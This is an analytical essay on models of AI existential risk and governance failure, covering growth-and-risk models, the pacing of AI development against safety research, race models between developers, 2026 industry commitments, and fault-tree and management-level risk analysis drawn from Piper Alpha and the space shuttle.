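Trammell and Aschenbrenner model bad policy only in its simplest form, as policy that follows a fixed timetable whatever happens to technology. In their example the hazard rate is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ falls as safety policy steadily improves. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the same policy improves too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

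They don't simulate a regulator who starts late or misjudges the danger, though their equations allow it. The next table uses the parameters of their simulation. In the "late" rows, society gives up nothing until 50 or 100 years after the best starting date, then follows the optimal policy. In the "underestimates" rows, the planner follows the policy that would be right for a smaller danger and never discovers the mistake. The figures after the first row are approximate calculations, not results from the paper.

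| What the planner does | Chance of survival from year 75 |
|---|---|
| Follows the optimal policy | 65% |
| Starts 50 years late | 61% |
| Starts 100 years late | 43% |
| Underestimates the danger by a factor of 2 | 50% |
| Underestimates the danger by a factor of 10 | 13% |
| Never gives up anything | 0% |

A delay of 50 years does less harm than one might expect, because the late planner corrects her policy completely on the day she starts. If she started a century late, she would have to cut consumption by about 71% at once, which no real government could do, so the figures for delay are probably too optimistic. A permanent misjudgement by a factor of two does more harm than one might expect, because the planner allows too much risk in every later century. The figures for misjudgement are too pessimistic if people learn from accidents.

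Whether acceleration is harmful depends on what triggers the safety policy. Suppose the same ten-year leap happens in year 75, and the policy starts 50 years late. If the policy starts when technology reaches a certain level, the leap brings it forward too, and the chance of survival rises by 0.7 percentage points, as before. If it starts in a fixed calendar year, for example because a treaty takes that long to negotiate, the world has ten more years' worth of technology by then and no protection against it, and the chance of survival falls from about 61% to 59%.

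If the starting year is fixed, the leap becomes harmful once the policy is more than about 17 years late, which is not an extreme delay by the standards of international negotiation. The calculation assumes that nobody speeds up the policy in response to faster technology. That is too pessimistic, but some of the effect remains even if governments are only partly unresponsive. The paper's claim that only severe and lasting failures reverse its conclusion therefore depends on governments reacting to technology, even if late.

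A government can also miss the danger because things seem to be going well. If AI made people richer while the danger it posed grew unnoticed, rising incomes would seem to prove the technology safe. Wealth can't make people more careful, as it does in the Kuznets curve, if they don't notice the danger. In the table above, a large mistake of this kind is far worse than a delay.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study scenarios of existential risk and economic growth under transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the whole economy. They call for stronger safeguards so that its economic benefits don't come with irreversible harm. The paper's April 2026 revision concludes that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that the world currently invests too little.

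### Pacing AI when nobody knows how well safety research works

The planner in *Existential Risk and Growth* can buy safety at any time. This assumption may not hold for AI, because safety depends on research that takes time and may not work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this problem. In it, a regulator wants to make two promises about a leading AI company: the hazard rate will never exceed a ceiling, and no advance will come more than a year late, because a rival would otherwise catch up.

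Gan's hazard rate combines the two kinds of danger:

$$\lambda=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-Z}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the company's best model. The first term, $h(F)$, is the state risk of operating a model that capable, and $k(F)\dot F$ is the transition risk of advancing to a stronger one. $Z$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against both. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk of each advance unchanged, so it helps only if researchers use the time to increase $Z$.

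The numbers in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to go from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its worked example gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan treats these numbers as one group's judgements, and notes that AI researchers surveyed with differently worded questions gave medians of only 5 to 10%.

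Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to comply. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, and that research is as productive as expected, each halving takes 2.9 months, so complying would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay.

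But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, even 30 months of safety research alone would be too short, and no rule can keep both promises. Above 69%, a simple rule works, in which the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so repeating the path takes only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. Between 57% and 69%, the paper leaves open whether any rule would work.

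At 69% productivity, this rule leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Customers lose about 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. The loss would be smaller if the regulator knew more. At the expected productivity, the version of the rule with the smallest loss requires only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

If safety research turns out to be half as productive as expected, no policy can keep both promises, so a regulator who breaks one has not failed to carry out a feasible policy. Any failure came earlier, when the regulator made both promises without knowing whether they could be kept together, or when nobody paid for research that could have settled the question.

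Delay by the regulator also does more harm in Gan's model than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. At full speed, the company exceeds the ceiling from about month 13, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A regulator who waits for clear signs of danger may have only weeks left to act, but the necessary knowledge takes more than a year to build. This depends on the assumed 18-month timetable, which could be badly wrong.

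The model assumes that the company obeys the rule. It represents the rival only as a one-year limit on delay, so the rival never reacts. The fall from 75% to 8% is therefore an estimate of what a rule could achieve with full compliance. Estimating its effect in practice would also require the probability that a government adopts the rule in time and that the company complies.

### One planner for the whole world

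The most serious objection to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is that it assumes governance does not fail. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that the first draft treats policy on existential risk as a single decision that maximises utility for the whole world, which leaves out war and competition. For example, a planner who governed everyone would never have built nuclear arsenals, because there would have been nobody to deter. A commenter quoted Shulman's objection in the discussion of leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner presented the draft.

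Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this in their 2024 paper. They say that bad policy can reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. They reply that the planner doesn't have to be perfect. As long as governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption in roughly the right way, growth makes that happen sooner. Anyone who wants to slow technology for safety's sake must therefore believe that policy failure will be severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit.

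That is a fair way to divide up the argument, but the main question depends on evidence outside the model. Spending gives a rough indication. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, 1% would be about $300 billion. Ord estimated that the whole world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that figure greatly understates the total sacrifice, because it leaves out the income people forgo when regulation blocks risky activities. But even a total a hundred times higher would be only $10 billion.

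Other critics have asked about timing. A commenter on a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noted that in one of its graphs, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years, and that people who worry about AI mostly think in terms of 20 to 100 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner address this indirectly in their slides for a January 2025 conference. They make a claim only about total risk over all time, and agree that acceleration may raise the hazard rate in the short term and that people who care mainly about the short term may have reason to slow down.

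Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the model as part of his case against the time of perils. The authors say in a footnote that they believe the current model withstands his criticism, but they don't explain why there. The current model does give a reason for the hazard rate to fall, which many defenders of the time of perils had not done. In the model, a planner spends more on safety as it gets richer, so doubts about the time of perils become doubts about whether governments would act as the planner does.

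The result also applies only when everything that affects risk speeds up equally, including vaccines, monitoring and the institutions that use them. If AI advances faster while institutions stay as they are, the situation is closer to the fixed timetable, where acceleration can make survival impossible. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI could arrive soon, spending even a few years developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable.

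Popular accounts tend to omit these conditions. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, presents the 2024 paper and ends by warning that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." The words "Assuming adequate governance" appear in the article, but in a passage from the writer's own book about why rich countries can solve problems as they arise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

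A model without a single planner has to describe what each company and government would do for its own reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does this for rival developers and finds that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk that it ends in disaster.

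## Competition as a cause of governance failure

The planner in the previous section neglected safety only when the modeller assumed she would start late or underestimate the danger. In a race model, the neglect can result from competition instead of being assumed. Developers choose their levels of safety at the same time, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. If all the developers would do better with more safety, but none would gain by adding it alone, competition has caused a governance failure.

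### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

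A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ they don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

If two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$ know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose total safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which raises its expected utility by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The team gains overall, so it makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way.

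As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The cuts stop paying when the gain per unit of safety given up equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or total safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. For the two teams, $s$ is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each still wins half the time, so neither has gained on the other, and both have seen their expected payoff fall from 0.5 to 0.25. An agreement to keep $s$ at 1 would double both payoffs, but each team could then profit by breaking it.

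### What the teams know about each other

Knowledge of capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, $x$, but not its rival's, it chooses $s = x/2$ in equilibrium. When the rival follows this rule, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A team with capability $x$ then wins with probability $2(x-s)$ and expects a payoff of $2s(x-s)$, which is highest at $s = x/2$. The more capable team always wins. Its average capability is 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

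If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team would drop all its precautions to win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows without falling behind. The lead averages 1/3, which allows a third of full safety, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

The next table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive to a milder race, with enmity at 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=5$ | 5 teams, $\mu=5$ |
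|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Risk is never higher when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, than when they know more.

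That last result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a small lead raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and abandon caution. Unless small leads are very decisive, the relaxing effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private information. Their historical example is the first atomic bomb, which Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

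Information is more valuable still if rivals can respond to it. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time, and safety knowledge advances steadily at a speed $g$, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the simplest case the hazard rate in that zone is a constant, $\lambda$. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the hazard rate:

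- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would gain by racing.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.
- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, in units that don't correspond to calendar years. Between them, both firms prefer restraint, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. In one example, a leader gets 0.345 from racing and 0.340 from slowing down, so a difference of 0.005 keeps both firms in a race they would rather avoid. A regulator might only need to convince each firm that the other will slow down. That wouldn't work below the lower cutoff, where the firms prefer to race. Society may still want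 them to stop, since the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide new AI models for some time before releasing them, it can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, restraint then survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once and can't punish anyone, so they can't use knowledge about rivals to enforce restraint.

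### Closing gaps and sharing safety research

A lagging state that catches up may make the world safer or more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. At the lowest of three levels of knowledge, a state can deploy only the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the middle level, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level, it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. More powerful versions are more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

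Closing the technology gap between two states lowers the risk when enmity is high and the laggard's primitive technology has a decent chance of winning. In that situation the laggard deploys technology it barely understands, and catching up would let it get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the primitive technology is poor, the laggard waits while it is behind, so catching up raises the risk by giving it a reason to deploy. When enmity is low enough, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, so there is no risk whether or not the gap closes.

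Safety research can also increase the danger. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, each deployment of the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The states avoid the most powerful version if its risk is above about 20%, but use it at every stage if its risk is below about 17%. Research that lowers this risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads them to switch from a version with a 5% risk to one with a 16% risk. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the states are already using the powerful version. Safety research also helps more often when enmity is high, because the states are then more often using the powerful version already. Stafford and colleagues consider only the least risky equilibrium, so real rivals could face greater danger.

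I doubt that many safety results are so badly timed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder effect among three companies that can adjust their speed gradually. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. Because the companies respond by going faster, it falls only to 66%.

Rivals can also attach a condition to sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement.

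### What a regulator would have to change

Gan's earlier model represented the rival only as a one-year limit on delay. The new paper, dated November 2026, keeps the assumed scenario but includes three companies that choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable.

The model turns on how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. Under a rule that binds all three and maximises their joint profit, the answer is 0.25% of cumulative hazard, which just covers the cost of getting the profits a month later. A company acting alone needs

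$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi = 3(0.25\%)+7.5\%\times 2\times 0.5\approx 8.3\%.$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and $\pi$ the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term comes from competition for the winner's share. A company acting alone refuses delays that would be worth 33 times their cost to the industry.

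| Rule for all three companies | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| At least 25% must go to safety, up from 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit on capability research, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The safety requirement helps, but less than it would if the companies didn't speed up in response. These figures are illustrative, and because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to spend 50% on capability, the model can't be evidence that they really would. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common limit also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after each company already bears the full hazard of its own research closes only 39%.

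Regulation can also raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. But in a market with few firms, each may use extra resources partly for safety, so a cap on computing power could make AI more dangerous. The effect of a rule also depends on whom it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) represents regulation as a minimum investment in safety, set separately for the developer of a general model and the specialists who adapt it. Because the developer moves first, it may leave safety work to the specialists if the law binds only them.

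### How much depends on the assumptions

In most models of an AI race, the winner gets nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that several advanced AI systems could coexist, and that companies could test one another's models or share exceptional profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything. Nobody has measured this advantage for AI, but in Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

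The models also assume that safety costs speed. Armstrong and colleagues charge a team one point of score for each point of safety. Suppose the price is $k$ points instead. The equilibrium level of safety becomes

$$s=\frac{\mu}{ken},$$

up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster falls from 50% at $k=1$ to 33% at $k=0.75$, and to zero at $k=0.5$. If safety work improves performance, $k$ is negative and every team chooses total safety, however much the teams hate each other.

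There are good reasons to think that $k$ is sometimes low. A weapon with a design flaw may fail in combat, and customers have little use for an AI system that ignores their instructions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that understands the technology better can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. They also accept that the design with the greatest military advantage might sometimes be the safest in some respects. They claim only that military advantage and safety conflict often enough to be worth studying.

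This argument is strongest for failures that users see often. Customers can't observe a one-in-a-thousand chance of a global catastrophe, and buying from the safer company gives them no special protection from a disaster that affects everyone. So $k$ is probably higher for catastrophic risk than for everyday reliability, especially when the precaution is a long delay before release.

Finally, the models treat each company or country as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players, which it compares to the United States and China, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. In practice, a government that wants to slow down has to persuade or compel the companies on its territory.

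### The record of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The new version dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

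A race model would predict that Anthropic would make a pause depend on its rivals. The models differ, however, on how useful the old pledge was. According to UChicago Harris (2026), part of the university where two of the authors work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's main example, rivals ignore a small act of restraint and only partly follow a large one. The policy change doesn't show that Anthropic now spends less on safety, or that it would have kept the pledge without competitors. Whether the change was a governance failure depends on whether a pause would have lowered total risk, which depends on what other companies would have done during it.

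Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September calling for the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon expressed support.

Executives who call for a slowdown while racing may be sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful AI is worth 10 to the company that builds it, that every company loses 20 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Building the AI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so no company would do it alone. If a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −8, and entering with an even chance of winning is worth −5. The company therefore enters, though it would prefer a rule that stopped everyone, which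 would be worth 0. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms behave this way once the market is large enough.

The essay is also consistent with less flattering explanations. Critics say that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Public support is easy for an executive to give, and it doesn't show that any company has slowed down. Accepting a binding limit that cost the company money would be much better evidence.

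The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but contains no such limit. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't address speed. He concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, as in the second row of the table above.

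The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, before Amodei's essay. According to its title, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. The letter shows that many people inside the companies want governments to help. Because the signatories chose themselves, it can't show what share of the staff agree. It also can't show whether the signatories have any influence over how fast their employers move. A race model with one decision-maker per company leaves out their disagreement with management. A company might neglect safety because its rivals leave it no choice, or because the employees who object can't stop a release.

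## Tracing technical failures back to organisations and regulators

Race models explain why a company might neglect safety, but they don't identify the specific failures that follow, such as a skipped test or an unanswered alarm. Engineers who study nuclear plants, spacecraft and oil platforms start with the accident, work out which technical failures could cause it, and then look for the decisions that made those failures likely.

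### Fault trees

*Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, defines probabilistic risk assessment as an attempt to establish what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. According to NASA (2016), all commercial nuclear plants in the United States now practise it. The method suits systems that have rarely or never failed as a whole, because analysts can split the system into parts and estimate how likely each part is to fail from whatever data exist.

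A fault tree is one standard way to break an accident down into its causes. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works down, joining causes with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where they must happen together.

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea burned in July 1988, killing 167 people and causing more than $3 billion of damage. Paté-Cornell, in *Managing Fire Risk Onboard Offshore Platforms* (1995), uses a fault tree to analyse the emergency water pumps of such a platform. There is an electric pump and a manual one, and both need water from the same inlet. The top event, $T$, is that no water arrives:

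$$T = W \text{ or } \big[(E \text{ or } C \text{ or } P)\text{ and }(A \text{ or } O \text{ or } M)\big].$$

The water inlet can fail ($W$). The electric pump cannot be used if the power supply ($E$), the cables ($C$) or the pump itself ($P$) fails. The manual pump cannot be used if fire blocks the access route ($A$), no operator is available ($O$) or the pump fails ($M$). There are therefore ten ways to lose the water. Either the inlet fails, or both pumps are disabled by one of nine pairs of failures, each combining one electric pump failure with one manual pump failure.

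Paté-Cornell gives formulas for this system but no probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven parts independently has a 5% chance of failing when needed. Each pump is then unavailable 14.3% of the time, and both are unavailable together 2.0% of the time. Including inlet failures raises the chance that the system is unavailable to 6.9%. Buying an electric pump that never breaks would lower this only to 6.3%, while a perfect inlet would lower it to 2.0%. Crews could close the inlet to protect divers. One of Paté-Cornell's proposals is to forbid this and protect divers another way, which is much cheaper than buying a pump.

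The failures are not independent in a fire, because if the cables run alongside the route to the manual pump, the same flames destroy both. Paté-Cornell therefore makes every probability depend on where the fire starts and how severe it is. She also adds a second model, with twelve states, of the fire spreading to the cables and the access route. On Piper Alpha, the crew had switched the diesel pumps to manual mode and then could not reach them.

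### System, action, management

A fault tree can include the event "no operator available" without showing why nobody was there. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) object in *The SAM Framework* that classical risk analysis concentrates on the physical system and leaves out the causes of human error. Their alternative, System-Action-Management (SAM), adds two levels above the physical system. Paté-Cornell and Murphy explain that it came out of studies of Piper Alpha, the space shuttle's heat shield and anaesthesia.

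The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, part of a review of a risk study on oil shipping in Alaska, works through the example of a ship that loses power and runs aground.

At the system level, the analyst estimates the chance that the engine fails, that the crew can't control the drift, that the ship grounds, and that the hull breaks and spills a given amount of oil. Each probability depends on the events before it and on outside conditions such as the waves. At the action level, the analyst asks how people's actions affect those probabilities. Poor maintenance makes engine failure more likely, and an unskilled crew is worse at controlling the drift. At the management level, the analyst asks why the maintenance was poor or the crew unskilled. The quality of maintenance depends largely on time and money, and the crew's skill depends largely on hiring and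 training.

If $m$ is a state of management and $a$ the resulting quality of people's actions, the probability of the accident is

$$P(\text{accident})=\sum_m P(m)\sum_a P(a\mid m)\,P(\text{accident}\mid a).$$

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. A ship's engine fails in 1% of years with good maintenance and 4% with poor maintenance, and a tenth of the ships that lose power run aground. The yearly risk of grounding is therefore 0.1% with good maintenance and 0.4% with poor maintenance. Maintenance is poor 20% of the time under owners with ample budgets and 70% of the time under owners with tight budgets, so the risk is 0.16% with an ample budget and 0.31% with a tight one. If half the owners have tight budgets, the average risk is 0.235%. Giving every owner an ample budget would cut the average risk by about a third without changing the ships' design.

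This assumes that money affects groundings only through maintenance. Suppose that owners with tight budgets also hire worse crews, who run aground in a fifth of power failures instead of a tenth. The risk for those owners doubles to 0.62%, the average risk rises to 0.39%, and giving every owner an ample budget would now remove 59% of that average. A model that leaves out one link between management and the machinery can therefore miss much of the value of better management, and its other numbers would not reveal the omission.

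The Alaska study instead took the shortcut of assuming that human error causes 80% of the risk and technical failure the other 20%. The National Academies reject this rule because the proportion varies between ships and between types of accident, and because the rule can count the same maintenance error twice, as human error and as the technical failure it produces. Their more fundamental objection is that anyone who traces causes back far enough will find a human decision behind virtually every failure, so the share depends on where the analyst stops. The same objection would apply to a claim that governance failure accounts for 80% of AI risk.

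Paté-Cornell traced the Piper Alpha accident back to how the company accounted for profit and to the government. Maintenance workers had replaced a pump's safety valve with a temporary cover without tagging it properly. The night operators didn't know and tried to restart the pump. The work-permit system had failed to pass information between shifts, which she attributed to pressure to produce. Oil companies often judged production and refining as separate profit centres, so when crude prices fell, the production side could protect its margins only by cutting costs, often in inspection and maintenance. Her earlier *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (1993) lists this way of defining profit centres among the organisational roots. The British government wanted North Sea oil quickly, and its regulators overlooked important safety issues.

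The fault tree can include these findings. For example, letting less experienced people run the platform simultaneously raises the chances that a fire starts, that it spreads to the pumps, and that no operator is available when the automatic pump fails.

Paté-Cornell concludes from this that oil companies, not regulators, should bear final responsibility for safety, because relying on outside inspectors encourages an "us-against-them mentality". The same history could also support a case for better regulators. Her analysis can't show which remedy is better, because she studied one platform that burned and didn't compare it with platforms that had similar managers and regulators but no fire.

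### The shuttle's heat tiles

Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck applied the approach, with numbers, to an accident that had not happened. NASA's space shuttle had thousands of tiles on its underside to protect it from the heat of re-entry, and maintaining them between flights took a lot of time. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) divides the surface into zones and estimates four probabilities for each:

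- that a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is weak;
- that neighbouring tiles follow it;
- that heat burns through the resulting gap;
- that the burn-through destroys something critical underneath.

About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk, so an average tile in that group was about 32 times as dangerous as an average tile outside it. Some of the riskiest tiles were outside the hottest areas, because the risk also depended on what lay beneath each tile. The study recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the riskiest tiles and reinforce the insulation on the external fuel tank and boosters, since pieces of it could break off at launch and hit them. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck calculated that such improvements could cut the probability of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70%. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell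 and Dillon, 2001) reports that the tiles contributed around 10% of the shuttle's total risk, so this would have removed about 7% of the total.

The debris also exposed an organisational problem. One NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the tiles, so the people who had to deal with the damage could not prevent it.

In 2003, insulating foam from the tank struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the investigators attributed the accident to the foam and to "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". Nine years earlier, the tile study had identified the source of the debris and the gap between the two centres. It did not fully predict the accident, because it covered the tiles and the foam hit the front edge of the wing, which had a different kind of heat protection.

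Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA required risk analysts to use the opinions of its own experts, who put the chance that a booster rocket would fail at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Estimates for the whole shuttle based on those opinions were around one in several thousand. A 1995 study for NASA built its estimate up from components and put the chance between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. The programme eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or one in about 68 flights. Two losses are too few to confirm an estimate precisely, but they are hard to reconcile with one in several thousand.

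IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* attributes the more than thousandfold spread among early risk estimates to political pressure as well as scarce data. So an organisation can weaken its safeguards and also distort the estimate of how weak they are. Analysts had erred in the other direction during the Apollo programme, when they used deliberately pessimistic inputs. The results were alarming and plainly at odds with experience, and NASA lost interest in the method for years.

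### Common causes

A common cause is one condition that makes several safeguards fail, or several pathways more likely, at the same time. Fire is a common cause in the pump example. In an organisation, it may be a shortage of money, a deadline or a manager who dislikes bad news. Including common causes that affect several pathways requires a larger model.

Suppose a dangerous fault has a 10% chance of appearing in any year and causes a catastrophe only if it gets past two safeguards, which for an AI company might be a test before release and monitoring afterwards. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time in a normal year and 50% of the time in a year when the company is under budget pressure, which happens in 30% of years. Within a given year, the two safeguards fail independently.

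In a normal year, both safeguards fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Under budget pressure, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

$$0.1\times(0.7\times 0.01+0.3\times 0.25)=0.0082,$$

or 0.82%.

An analyst who doesn't know about the budget would see only that each safeguard fails 22% of the time on average (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%). If she treats the failures as independent, she gets 0.1 × 0.22², or 0.48%. Her answer is 41% too low, even though both failure rates are correct, because the two safeguards are more likely to fail in the same years.

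The error has an exact form. If $q$ is the failure probability of each safeguard, and it varies from year to year, then

$$\text{average of }q^2=(\text{average of }q)^2+\text{variance of }q.$$

Here that is 0.0484 + 0.0336 = 0.082, where 0.0336 is the variance, which the analyst left out. Two safeguards that each failed 22% of the time in every year would give 0.48%.

It gets worse as safeguards are added, as the next table shows. The third safeguard in it behaves like the other two.

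| | Yearly risk if failures are treated as independent | True yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards | 0.48% | 0.82% |
| Three safeguards | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| Two safeguards, no budget pressure in any year | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Adding a third safeguard leaves almost four times as much risk as removing budget pressure, although a calculation that assumes safeguards fail independently rates the two about equally. More than 90% of the original 0.82% risk comes from the years of budget pressure, so adding another underfunded check does little to address its main source.

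Budget pressure may also make the fault itself more likely, for instance because engineers rush. If the chance of a fault still averages 10% but is 20% in the pressured years and about 5.7% in the others, the yearly risk rises to 1.54%. That is more than three times the independent estimate, although no average failure rate has changed.

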